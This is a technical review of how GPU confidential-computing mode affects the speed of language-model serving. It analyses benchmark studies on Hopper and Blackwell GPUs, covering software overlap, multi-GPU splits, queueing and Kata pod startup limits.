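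They also concluded that large models have almost no overhead, but their evidence is weak. They tested Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit on one GPU. The H100 NVL can read the resulting 35 GB or so of weights from its memory in about 9 milliseconds, yet the server took about 400 milliseconds per token. With software this slow, almost any delay from confidential mode would look negligible. In the two smaller models, confidential mode added 0.6–0.7 milliseconds per token on the H100. If a well-optimized 70-billion-parameter model took 20 milliseconds per token, a delay of that size would add about 3%.

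Zhu and colleagues' data also provide little support for their claim that longer conversations reduce the loss. On the H100, the loss for the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 7.2% for the shortest conversations to 6.7% for the longest. For the 14-billion-parameter model on the H200, it rose from 5.7% to 6.4%.

Their baseline is also somewhat unclear. They describe switching the GPU's confidential mode on and off, but not whether the VM's memory stayed encrypted when that mode was off. If it did, their figures leave out the CPU's share of the overhead. Zhu and Yin worked at Phala, and Yin later co-wrote the company's B300 study.

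Chrapek and colleagues, a university group, got similar results with a newer version of vLLM. Serving Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they found losses of 4.4% to 7.5%, which were smallest for large batches and long prompts. They compared a confidential Azure machine with a non-confidential one of a different type, so small differences between the machines may have affected the result.

In the same study, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a TDX server without a GPU when batches were small, because most of the GPU's capacity went unused. The costs per token were equal at a batch size of about 128. For a small model with few users, choosing the wrong kind of machine could therefore raise costs by far more than the 4–8% overhead of confidential mode.

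### Why a newer server can lose a third

Asad and Grunseid measured a 34–39% loss on a B200 running Qwen3-8B on a released version of SGLang, about five times what Zhu and colleagues found for a model of the same size. The main cause is a feature that makes newer servers faster in normal mode.

In each step of generating tokens, the GPU takes time G to run the model. The main processor takes time P to update its records of each request, choose the requests for the next batch and prepare their inputs. A simple server does these jobs one after the other, so each step takes G + P.

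Recent versions of SGLang and vLLM prepare the next step while the GPU is still working on the current one. The server can do this without first reading the new tokens, because they are already on the GPU and can go straight into the next step. If P is shorter than G, the GPU hardly ever waits and a step takes little more than G.

The processor still needs a copy of each token eventually, to send text to the user and detect when an answer has ended. In confidential mode, the request for this copy blocks, so the server can't prepare the next step until the GPU finishes the current one. Each step therefore takes G + P again.

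Asad and Grunseid's measurements fit this explanation. With 64 requests at once, confidential mode raised the time per output token from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds and the time to first token from 259 to 409 milliseconds. GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%. Power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts, but throughput fell by more, so the GPU used about 29% more energy for each token, though Asad and Grunseid conclude from such power readings that confidential mode does not increase energy use.

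Larger batches did not reduce the loss in this test, which was 34.4% with 16 requests and 38.9% with 64. Confidential mode added about 2.2 milliseconds to each step with 16 requests and 3.7 with 64, if the length of a step is approximated as the number of requests divided by the throughput. P probably grew with the batch, because the processor has more records to update when there are more requests.

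vLLM 0.22 lost about as much, 33.5%, with a 9-billion model and eight requests. Asad and Grunseid attribute this mainly to slow kernel submissions, though the blocked copy could account for some of it too. When they turned CUDA graphs off, the loss grew to 48%. That setting would be a poor choice anyway, since it made the server about seven times slower in normal mode.

The older version of vLLM that Zhu and colleagues used probably had less overlap to lose. The 8-billion-parameter model has about 16 GB of weights, which an H100 NVL can read in about 4 milliseconds, but each token took 7.6 milliseconds even in normal mode, so the GPU was probably already idle for part of each step. Slower submissions on Blackwell GPUs likely widen the gap between the old results and the new ones.

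### Running without overlap

Some models can't use overlap, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that carries a running internal state from each token to the next. SGLang turns overlap off for this model in both modes, so confidential mode has none to remove. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 2.8% with 16 requests and 1.7% with 64.

The loss of about 2% reported as the hardware floor is better understood as a fixed delay per token. Confidential mode added 0.33 milliseconds per token with 16 requests, 0.35 with 32 and 0.36 with 64. This is less than 2% for a model that takes 22 milliseconds per token, but the same delay would add about 6% for Qwen3-8B, which takes 5.48 milliseconds.

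The cause of this remaining delay is uncertain. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to about 11 microseconds of encryption setup per step, but the delay they measured is roughly 30 times as long. Submissions that remain outside the CUDA graphs could account for some of the difference.

### Moving the copy to another thread

A small software change can restore the overlap. The server's main thread hands the copy request to a worker thread, which waits for the GPU while the main thread prepares the next step. When the tokens arrive, the main thread collects them and sends them to users. The copy takes as long as before, but the GPU no longer has to wait for it.

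Asad and Grunseid tested a version of SGLang with such a worker on Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model with compressed weights. With 1,024-token prompts, 256-token answers and 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, results ranged from 0.2% faster to 0.6% slower than in normal mode. They then tried ten combinations of prompt and answer length with 32 simultaneous requests. The median loss was 1.2%, and the worst was 6.5%, with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers.

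The summary gives the patched loss as under 1%, which holds for the first of these tests but not the second. The patch alone doesn't explain the drop from 39% to under 1%, because the two figures come from different models. The larger model takes much longer per token, so a fixed delay adds a smaller percentage to its time.

A better estimate comes from a test in which the patches cut the time per output token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid do not name the model, but the times are close to those of Qwen3-8B, which took 5.48 milliseconds in normal mode. If it was the same model under the same load, the patched server was within about 3% of normal speed. Besides using the worker, the patched version stopped requesting pinned memory, which brings no benefit in confidential mode, and timed competing kernels with a clock that still works in that mode. The worker probably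 accounts for most of the improvement, since the blocked copy caused most of the loss.

In mid-2026, released software did not yet include the worker as standard. Asad and Grunseid's 34–39% loss came from a released version of SGLang, 0.5.13.post1. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* presents the worker as an SGLang improvement, but the B300 test it describes used version 0.5.12 with a separate patch. In late June 2026, Verma and Drean wrote that TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running language models, and a patched SGLang moved the copy to a worker, while vLLM did not. vLLM users could turn overlap off or apply a patch like Yin and Wang's.

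Both projects release new versions often, so an operator should check whether the version they plan to run includes the worker. Benchmark results for a confidential GPU also need to include the version and any patches, because these can matter more than the choice of GPU.

### Model size, batch size and prompt length

The same delay causes a larger percentage slowdown when tokens normally take less time. If a token normally takes *t* milliseconds and confidential mode adds *d*, the loss in generation speed is *d*/(*t* + *d*). The table gives both times for several tests. The times for Zhu and colleagues and for Wang and colleagues are calculated from the tokens per second that each request received.

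| Test | Normal (ms per token) | Confidential (ms per token) | Added (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 8 billion, H100, one request | 7.56 | 8.11 | 0.55 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 8 billion, H200, one request | 7.53 | 8.26 | 0.73 |
| Asad and Grunseid, vLLM, 9 billion, 8 requests | 4.51 | 6.79 | 2.28 |
| Asad and Grunseid, unpatched SGLang, 8 billion, 64 requests | 5.48 | 8.28 | 2.80 |
| Asad and Grunseid, no overlap, 120 billion, 64 requests | 21.81 | 22.17 | 0.36 |
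| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B, overloaded | 35.09 | 39.71 | 4.62 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B, overloaded | 19.92 | 22.81 | 2.89 |

Wang and colleagues' server had the largest added delay in the table, but its percentage loss was less than half that of unpatched SGLang because each token took so long in normal mode. Faster GPUs and better software shorten the normal time per token, so the percentage loss from confidential mode will grow unless the added delay shrinks too.

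This also explains why two studies seem to disagree about model size. In both, the model that spent less time on each token lost more performance. Zhu and colleagues found smaller losses with larger models, while Wang and colleagues found a larger loss with Qwen3-30B-A3B than with Mistral-7B. But Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and it generated tokens faster than Mistral-7B did.

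The same reasoning probably explains much of the high loss that Schambach and colleagues measured on an H200. They served an 8-billion-parameter model with TensorRT-LLM, which NVIDIA had optimized for speed. Their model used one byte per weight, so it was half the size of the version that Zhu and colleagues used. An H200 NVL can read 8 GB of weights in 1.7 milliseconds, so even a 1-millisecond delay could be a large share of each token's time. The loss fell from about 39% with one request to 26% with 64. Their version of TensorRT-LLM was also much older than the patched one that Verma and Drean tested, which had an overhead as low as 1%. Schambach and colleagues used a pre-production server, so their exact figures are less reliable.

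(Schambach and colleagues also timed attestation of the VM and GPU together, with the verifier on the same machine. It took 1.16 seconds on average. This adds to startup time but does not affect serving.)

Longer prompts usually reduce the percentage loss because the GPU spends more time computing before it has to communicate. In Schambach and colleagues' single-request tests, time to first token increased by 38% for 32-token prompts and 11% for 1,024-token prompts. In Verma and Drean's tests on one B300, vLLM lost 22% of its throughput with short requests and 11% with long ones. The added delay can be tiny even when the percentage is large. For the two smaller models Zhu and colleagues tested, time to first token rose by 18–26%, or 5–11 milliseconds.

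Server settings can affect the wait for the first token far more than confidential mode does. With Nemotron-3-Super and 16 requests, Asad and Grunseid measured an average wait of 1,058 milliseconds in normal mode and 1,114 in confidential mode. When they also used CUDA graphs to process prompts, the waits fell to 355 and 380 milliseconds.

Splitting up long prompts can also add overhead. Many servers use chunked prefill, which processes a long prompt in pieces so that other users' answers don't stall. Park and Thans found that this increased the overhead of confidential mode, because each piece requires another round of encrypted communication.

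They also found that torch.compile, a PyTorch feature that merges small pieces of GPU work into larger ones, sped up both vLLM and SGLang in normal mode but slowed SGLang down in confidential mode. Park and Thans attribute this to how SGLang fixes its graphs in advance and tries out many versions of each kernel. GPU timers are unreliable in confidential mode, which may also lead SGLang to pick slow versions. This could be one reason SGLang's losses reached about 40% in their tests while vLLM's stayed below 12%.

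### Queues and latency

Wang and colleagues report that confidential mode increased the average time to first token by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These figures mostly reflect time requests spent in queues. Mistral-7B took an average of 280 seconds to return its first token in normal mode and 341 seconds in confidential mode, far longer than any usable service would allow.

The waits were so long because requests arrived much faster than the server could answer them. In normal mode, an average Mistral-7B request ran for 35.2 seconds after the first token at 28.5 tokens per second, so an answer had about 1,000 tokens. The server produced 1,459 tokens per second across all requests, enough to finish about 1.46 requests per second, but Wang and colleagues sent 10 per second. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they sent 5 per second to a server that could finish about one.

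A simple calculation shows how much of the increase the queue can explain. Suppose requests arrive at a rate λ and the server finishes them at a lower rate μ. The *n*th request arrives after *n*/λ seconds but can't start until about *n*/μ seconds, so:

Wait of the *n*th request ≈ *n* × (1/μ − 1/λ)

For Mistral-7B, μ is about 1.46 in normal mode and 1.24 in confidential mode, and λ is 10. The term in parentheses is then 0.586 seconds in normal mode and 0.707 seconds in confidential mode, so the formula predicts a 21% increase. The measured increase was 21.8%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the formula predicts a 26% increase, and the measured increase was 27.8%. Lower throughput therefore accounts for almost all of the increase in waiting time, so the longer waits give little independent evidence about how confidential mode affects latency.

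The average wait also depends on how long the test ran. If Wang and colleagues had sent twice as many requests at the same rate, it would have roughly doubled in both modes. The time spent generating the answer after the first token is a more useful measure for operators, and it rose by about 15% for both models.

The closed-loop tests avoid the runaway queue by keeping a fixed number of requests in progress. Mistral-7B peaked at 1.54 requests per second in normal mode and 1.32 in confidential mode, and Qwen3-30B-A3B peaked at 1.01 and 0.84. These peaks confirm that the fixed rates of 10 and 5 were far too high.

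The confidential Qwen server also reached its peak speed at a lower load than the normal server, with 32 requests in progress instead of 40. At 32 requests, the median time to first token was 2.9 seconds in normal mode and 20.8 seconds in confidential mode. Wang and colleagues warn against treating this sevenfold gap as typical, because only the confidential server was full at that load.

The median latency Wang and colleagues report is hard to reconcile with their throughput figures. In a closed loop, average latency equals the number of requests in progress divided by throughput. With 50 requests in progress, the Qwen throughput figures imply average latencies of about 50 seconds in normal mode and 60 in confidential mode, an increase of 20%. The reported median rose by only about 9%. A median can differ from an average, but a gap this large suggests that latency varied a lot between requests.

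Queues can also magnify the overhead at more realistic loads. Park and Thans found that the increase in total latency was often twice as large as the overhead in offline throughput, even when large batches gave the server enough capacity. A textbook queue with random arrivals shows how this can happen. If a server can handle 10 requests per second and receives 8, the average time in the system is 1/(10 − 8), or 0.5 seconds. If confidential mode cuts capacity by 10%, to 9 requests per second, the average doubles to 1/(9 − 8), or 1 second. Model servers process requests in batches, so the formula doesn't describe them exactly, but they also slow down sharply as they approach their limit.

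Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity, in line with their own losses, as a starting point for servers like theirs. That would be too much for a patched server with a large model and too little for an unpatched one with a small model, which would need 52–64% more capacity by Asad and Grunseid's figures.

### Swapping models and saved data

In all the results so far, the model stayed on the GPU. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues studied a server that offered three models but loaded only one at a time. Each request was for a 50-token answer from one of the models, and requests arrived in several patterns over 20 minutes. The server batched the requests for each model and swapped models as needed. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and took up 16–27 GB each.

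Throughput was 45–70% higher in normal mode, so confidential mode's throughput was 31–41% lower. About 70% of requests finished within 40 seconds in normal mode and 50% in confidential mode. With an 80-second limit, both modes finished more than 90% of requests, so the delay would matter less for work that can wait.

Slow model loading caused nearly all of this. Once a model was on the GPU, the server processed requests at the same rate in both modes. Moving one of these models to the GPU would take roughly 3–9 seconds at the copy speeds of 3.0–5.8 GB/s that other researchers measured on confidential H100s. Generating a 50-token answer takes much less time, so the GPU spent less than half of each run on inference even in normal mode.

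How well the result applies elsewhere depends on how often a server swaps. Collecting larger batches reduces swaps but makes some users wait longer. Of the strategies Martínez Ibarra and colleagues tried, the one that adjusted batch sizes to the deadline met the most deadlines, but it had clearly lower throughput than the others.

Park and Thans found similar problems with other data that crosses the encrypted link during serving. When GPU memory runs short, a server can move its stored record of a conversation to CPU memory and fetch it later, or delete the record and recompute it. In confidential mode, moving the record resulted in up to 50% higher total latency than recomputing it. Keeping part of the model in CPU memory had an overhead above 150%, which means throughput fell by more than 60%.

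Operators can often avoid these transfers. The three models in the swapping experiment total about 60 GB, so they would all have fit on the 80 GB GPU, though with less room for large batches. Larger models could each have their own GPU if demand is high enough to keep it busy.

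## Serving benchmarks across several GPUs

Splitting a model across GPUs adds further delay because the GPUs have to exchange data for every token. With patched server software, Blackwell machines lost less than 8% of their throughput in most tests, and about 15% when answers were short. With unpatched software, the loss ranged from a quarter to more than half. Like the single-GPU tests, these compared VMs without Kata.

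### Ways to split a model

Some models don't fit on one GPU. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, which need 397 GB at one byte each, while a B300 has about 287 GB of memory. The server also needs memory for its record of each conversation. Splitting a smaller model across GPUs can also speed it up, since each GPU reads only its share of the weights for each token.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and only a few of these process any given token. There are three common ways to divide such a model:

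- **Tensor parallelism** gives every GPU a slice of every layer. The GPUs add up their partial results in an all-reduce, usually twice per layer.
- **Expert parallelism** puts different experts on different GPUs. Each layer sends a token's data to the GPUs that hold its experts and then collects the results.
- **Data parallelism** gives each GPU its own copy of the model, or of part of it, and its own requests. GPUs with complete copies have nothing to exchange.

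Servers often combine these, for example by copying the attention layers to every GPU and spreading out the experts.

Tensor parallelism creates the most traffic that the GPUs have to wait for. In a ring all-reduce, a common way to combine the GPUs' partial results, N GPUs pass data around in 2(N − 1) rounds, and each GPU sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the data. Going from four GPUs to eight raises the number of rounds from 6 to 14, but the amount each GPU sends rises only from 1.5 to 1.75 times the size of the data. A fixed delay in each round therefore slows a model split across many GPUs much more than a slightly slower link does.

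### What Hopper and Blackwell protect

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a different multi-GPU design for each generation. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode gives all eight GPUs in a machine to one confidential VM and leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic for up to eight GPUs.

NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption on Hopper to improve performance. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose NVLink traffic, but adds that equipment for reading it may be hard to obtain. Performance losses measured on Hopper and Blackwell therefore correspond to different levels of protection.

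*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) argues that requiring one VM to take all eight Hopper GPUs hinders adoption, because research clusters and clouds commonly use fewer at a time.

Blackwell hardware is more flexible. Yin and Wang divided a B300 machine into groups of GPUs and ran two confidential VMs side by side, each with two GPUs. Setting up a group took 10–20 seconds. However, the VM's owner can't use attestation to check either the host software that creates these groups or the switches' routing tables.

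Kata pods can't yet benefit from this, because a pod with several GPUs must take every GPU on the host. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists such pods for the B200 and B300. It lists Hopper machines only for single-GPU use, though it notes that using several Hopper GPUs would require Protected PCIe.

### A patched server on B200s

Asad and Grunseid ran the most detailed multi-GPU tests. They used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token. They served it using SGLang with the asynchronous-copy patches and split it across eight B200s with tensor parallelism.

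One test point, repeated five times in each mode, used 32 simultaneous requests, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another. With the model on only four GPUs, the reduction was 1.5%.

In confidential mode, the four-GPU server produced 2,420 tokens per second, or 96–97% of what eight GPUs produced. Two such servers with 32 requests each would produce about 4,840 tokens per second in total, if they didn't slow each other down. One eight-GPU server with 64 requests produced 3,943 in confidential mode and 4,170 in normal mode. For this model, splitting eight GPUs between two servers could therefore more than make up for the overhead of confidential mode. An operator with a Kata pod would have to run both servers inside the same pod.

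Answer length strongly affected the percentage loss. The last column below estimates the time confidential mode added to a round of 32 answers, by dividing the tokens in the round by the throughput in each mode and taking the difference.

| Answer length (tokens) | Normal (tokens/s) | Confidential (tokens/s) | Loss | Added time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
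| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 2,048, single run | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 0.28 s |
| 2,048, repeated runs | 2,582–2,586 | 2,493–2,510 | 2.8–3.6% | 0.73–0.95 s |

Apart from the single run with 2,048-token answers, the added time stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 seconds while answer length grew eightfold. Most of the overhead therefore seems to occur once per request, during prompt processing, and longer answers spread it over more tokens. The figure of about 1% for 2,048-token answers is probably too low. Asad and Grunseid put the noise in single runs at about 2 percentage points, and another single run of the same test gave 4.8%.

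They attribute the overhead to the all-reduces during prompt processing, when the GPUs exchange results for many tokens at once. Encrypting that traffic probably explains only part of the overhead. In their separate test on four GPUs, all-reduces took about 19% longer in confidential mode, and the whole workload took 17% longer with 256-token answers. To cause that slowdown alone, all-reduces would have to take up about 90% of the normal running time, which is unlikely because that time includes generating the answers. Something else in prompt processing probably slows down, but the tests don't identify it.

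The loss grew with the number of simultaneous requests. It was indistinguishable from zero with one or eight requests, 3.4% with 16, and 5.4% with 64 or 128.

### Longer prompts

Asad and Grunseid ran two further tests to see how prompt length interacts with the way work is split across GPUs. Both used 32 requests at once and 256-token answers, with overlapping steps turned off. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs, with its attention layers split between pairs of GPUs. Qwen3.5-397B ran on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism, so each GPU handled attention for its own requests.

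| Prompt length (tokens) | MiniMax-M2.7, with tensor parallelism: loss | Added time per round | Qwen3.5-397B, without it: loss | Added time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 0.7 s | 11.1% | 1.2 s |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 1.3 s | 8.3% | 1.1 s |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 1.5 s | 2.2% | 0.5 s |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 3.1 s | 1.9% | 0.8 s |

With tensor parallelism, the added time roughly quadrupled as prompts grew longer, because longer prompts mean more data in every all-reduce. The added time showed no clear growth without tensor parallelism, so it became a smaller share of the longer processing time. Asad and Grunseid therefore recommend combining data parallelism for attention with expert parallelism when prompts are long.

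The direction makes sense, but Asad and Grunseid write that only the type of split differed, when the models and the number of GPUs differed too. Another of their results fits poorly. When MiniMax-M2.7 ran with tensor parallelism on eight GPUs, with 32,000-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, confidential mode was 0.4% faster than normal mode. That test had 16 requests at once, so if the added time in the table had carried over in proportion, the loss would have been about 5%. Some of the difference may be because that server had overlapping steps turned on.

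### NVIDIA's test on B300s

In the 2026 post that introduced its SGLang improvements, NVIDIA also reports a test of Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 machine. The server ran in a Docker container inside a TDX VM, and the answers had 1,024 tokens. The table gives the throughput losses.

| Requests at once | 1,024-token prompts | 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
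| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss is 4.9% with the shorter prompts and 2.8% with the longer ones. The post's headline figure is "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the 14 results reach that level. The best result is 99% and the average is about 96%, so the row closest to the expected load is a better guide for capacity planning than the headline figure.

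The table omits time to first token, although the post lists it among the metrics collected and the text above the table describes it as included. This omission is significant because Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that most of the remaining overhead comes before the first token. The time per output token changed by 0.9–8.1%, close to the change in throughput.

NVIDIA also doesn't say how many GPUs the server used or how it split the model across them. The normal-mode server ran without `--enable-symm-mem`, a setting that can speed up data exchange between GPUs. If the setting would have made that server faster, the loss relative to the fastest normal-mode server would be larger than the table suggests.

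Still, NVIDIA's results are similar to Asad and Grunseid's where the two overlap. With 32 requests, and 1,024 tokens in each prompt and each answer, NVIDIA measured a 6.3% loss. Asad and Grunseid, using a different model and GPU, measured 5.2% in one run and 7.0% in another.

### Tinfoil's tests on Hopper and Blackwell

Verma and Drean measured much larger losses in June 2026 for Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference. They ran Kimi K2.6, a large mixture-of-experts model, on eight B300s using vLLM without the asynchronous-copy patches. With one request and a short prompt, confidential mode raised the time per output token by 118%. The increase was 99% with four short requests, 69% with 16 longer ones and 49% with 32 longer ones.

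They also compared splits across four and eight GPUs. The table converts their results to throughput losses.

| Requests at once | Four GPUs | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

The wider split lost more performance at every load, as in Asad and Grunseid's tests, and the gap was largest with few requests. Verma and Drean recommend running two four-GPU copies instead of one eight-GPU server when latency matters.

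Most of these figures come from one run per mode, and some are inconsistent. The table lists a 54% loss for one request on eight GPUs, but elsewhere the post lists 48% for both one and four short requests. For one request, 54% is more plausible, because a 118% increase in time per token implies a 54% loss in generation speed.

Software probably causes much of the difference from the B200 results. Unpatched vLLM loses the overlap between steps. Blackwell's confidential mode also prevents the switches from adding up results, so some servers turn off the faster combined operations that rely on this. A patch to SGLang lets one of those operations run without the switches.

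The model's design may also contribute. On a single B300, Yin and Wang found losses of 25% and 28% for two mixture-of-experts models, compared with 13% and 14% for two models without experts. An unpatched server can therefore lose a lot of performance on a mixture-of-experts model even without traffic between GPUs.

For capacity planning on busy servers, Verma and Drean suggest allowing for an overhead of about 14% on Hopper and 25–30% on Blackwell. It isn't clear whether these figures are throughput losses or increases in time per token. An operator would need 43% more GPUs to make up for a 30% throughput loss, but only 30% more to make up for a 30% increase in time per token.

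The two main reasons reported for Hopper's lower overhead are that submitting work to the GPU slows down less, and that Hopper's switches can still add up results because Protected PCIe treats the switches as trusted. On a single H200, the throughput overhead was 8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

Speculative decoding, in which the server predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together, raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. The technique is usually faster but requires more communication between the CPU and GPU. Yin and Wang also measured a 2.4-times slowdown, one of their largest, in a single-request test that relied heavily on speculation.

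Speculation can still be worthwhile in confidential mode. If the overheads are treated as increases in time per token, a token that takes 10 milliseconds in normal mode without speculation and 5 with it would take 12.5 and 8.5 in confidential mode, at overheads of 25% and 70%. Speculation would still cut the time by about a third. If it saved only 20% in normal mode, the same overheads would make it slower than not speculating in confidential mode.

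### Commercial interests

Everyone who has published these multi-GPU serving results has a commercial interest in confidential computing. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, Tinfoil sells inference on them, and Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing services. Verda, a cloud company that rents eight-GPU confidential machines, advertises "up to 99% of full speed" on B200s and B300s.

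No university or other independent group appears to have published a comparable serving benchmark. Chrapek and colleagues, whose 2025 study came closest to independent work on the subject, wrote that no cloud provider then offered Blackwell's B100 in confidential mode. It is useful that NVIDIA's results agree with Asad and Grunseid's, but Asad and Grunseid relied on NVIDIA's patches, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. Tinfoil's results are somewhat stronger evidence that large losses occur, since Tinfoil sells confidential inference and has little reason to exaggerate the losses.

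All of these tests used Intel TDX. Verda's *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads* describes machines that use AMD SEV-SNP, and the company's documentation lists TDX support for its multi-GPU machines as "coming soon". Customers who rent these machines therefore can't rely on a published multi-GPU test of SEV-SNP.

### Serving across machines

The largest deployments use many machines. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) cites one that serves a DeepSeek model on 96 H100s, eight in each of 12 machines. This deployment spreads the model's experts across GPUs and uses separate groups of GPUs for prompt processing and generation. Separating the two tasks lets an operator tune each group, since prompt processing needs a lot of computation and generation depends more on memory speed. It also keeps long prompts from interrupting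 other users' answers.

Processing prompts and generating answers on separate machines requires a fast network. After processing a prompt, the first machine must send its record of the conversation to the machine that will generate the answer. Servers normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid report that GPU confidential mode blocks it. The data must instead go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and to the second GPU. The transfers out of the first GPU and into the second both use the slow encrypted path.

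One of Yin and Wang's tests involved 1.1 GiB of saved data per conversation. By a rough calculation, copying that much out of one GPU and into another at the speeds they measured on a B300 would take about 0.2 seconds, not counting time on the network. A direct transfer over a 400-gigabit network would take about 0.02 seconds in total. The server could hide some of the difference by sending data in pieces while still processing the prompt, but the copies would compete with its other traffic to the GPU.

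Splitting individual layers across machines would be harder still, because the GPUs would have to exchange data many times per token. The software may also default to a very slow path. When Yin and Wang disabled NVLink, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to ordinary network connections at about 10 MB/s. Confidential VMs can send data much faster than that, so the low speed was probably due more to poor configuration than to a hardware limit.

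Asad and Grunseid did not measure serving in which separate machines process prompts and generate answers, and Yin and Wang excluded networks between machines from their study. Verda calls training across several confidential machines "a hard problem that the industry is still solving". Trusted device connections based on TDISP could restore direct transfers, but both the GPU and the network card would have to support them.

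Another option is to connect more GPUs with NVLink so that a model doesn't need the ordinary network. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs at close to unencrypted speed. One rack would be enough for many models that now need several machines, but the document includes no serving benchmark to support the speed claim.

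## Reports from confidential pods with GPUs

Companies now run model servers in confidential Kata pods with GPUs, but they have published very little about how fast the pods are. Most of the evidence comes from engineering tickets, installation guides and talks. A ticket can show that someone hit a limit at least once, but it rarely records how many attempts failed or how an ordinary pod performed on the same machine, so readers can't calculate a percentage overhead from it. Installation guides mostly give time limits, which are the longest the software will wait, not how long a pod usually takes.

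### A four-minute boot in the cloud

The clearest report of a problem comes from Red Hat, which sells OpenShift, a commercial version of Kubernetes. On each OpenShift server, a program called CRI-O receives the kubelet's requests to create containers and passes them to a runtime such as Kata. CRI-O used to cancel any container creation that took longer than four minutes, and operators could not change this limit.

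Red Hat's *Downstream*, an undated ticket about its own product, reports that a confidential H100 machine in the cloud also took about four minutes to boot. Red Hat's *upstream*, a companion ticket about the open-source project, identifies the cloud as Microsoft's Azure and reports that the boot times exceeded the limit. Neither ticket gives the number of attempts, a breakdown of the four minutes by step, or a comparison with the boot time of a non-confidential H100 machine.

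A boot time this close to the limit can make a service unusable. If boot times are spread evenly around a four-minute limit, about half of all starts fail, and each failure wastes a boot on an expensive machine.

Red Hat has marked both tickets as done. The open-source fix lets operators change the limit with a setting called `container_create_timeout`, which is described in *crio.conf(5)*, the manual for CRI-O's configuration file. The default is still 240 seconds, but each runtime can have its own value, so an operator can give Kata pods more time without affecting ordinary containers. Release notes reproduced by Red Hat (2025) list the setting as new in CRI-O 1.35, which came out in December 2025.

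Changing this setting may not be enough, because the kubelet has its own limit and the shorter of the two applies. The kubelet's default is two minutes, so if an operator raises only CRI-O's limit to ten minutes, the kubelet will still cancel the request after two. Red Hat's engineers treated four minutes as the effective limit, so their kubelet's limit was presumably at least that long.

The new setting gives a slow machine more time to boot but does not speed up the boot. Red Hat lists its own ticket as resolved in version 1.12 of OpenShift sandboxed containers, its Kata product, without recording what changed. The boot may also have become faster, but the tickets contain no evidence of this.

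### Cloud machines and bare-metal pods

The four-minute figure is a poor guide to how long a Kata pod takes to start on bare metal. OpenShift uses peer pods on Azure, so Azure has to find and start a free H100 machine. On bare metal, the server is already running with its GPU in confidential mode, and Kata only has to launch a local VM. An ordinary H100 cloud machine might also take minutes to start, so encryption could account for very little of the delay.

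Two examples in the bare-metal guides suggest shorter startup times. Kata Containers provides a test pod that adds two lists of numbers on a GPU, with a command that waits up to 60 seconds for the pod to become ready. Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers on bare-metal servers* has a similar test, and its example output shows the pod running two minutes after it was created. If the instructions work as written and the output is real, both pods started within those times. However, neither test contacted a key service or loaded a model, and example output in a manual is weak evidence.

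Newer host software may also make these pods start faster than the older experiments without GPUs suggest. The slow firmware writes that Feldman-Fitzthum investigated had disappeared in a pre-release of Linux 6.11, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its reference architecture list Linux 6.17 or later as the host kernel.

Red Hat's GPU support is still in preview on both bare metal and Azure, and is less mature on Azure. NVIDIA describes its own architecture as generally available, but supports it only with containerd, an alternative to CRI-O. The four-minute CRI-O limit therefore doesn't apply to NVIDIA's supported design, though the kubelet's two-minute limit does.

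NVIDIA's release notes also list multi-GPU pods on H100 and H200 machines in Protected PCIe mode, but its supported platforms page does not. Operators with Hopper machines should check both pages for the version they plan to install.

### Why image-pull limits are so long

A confidential GPU pod pulls its container image only after its VM has booted with the GPUs attached, so the GPUs sit idle during the download. A pod with eight GPUs that takes ten minutes to pull its image wastes 80 GPU-minutes. An ordinary pod also holds its GPUs during a pull, but it can often skip the pull by using a copy cached on the host.

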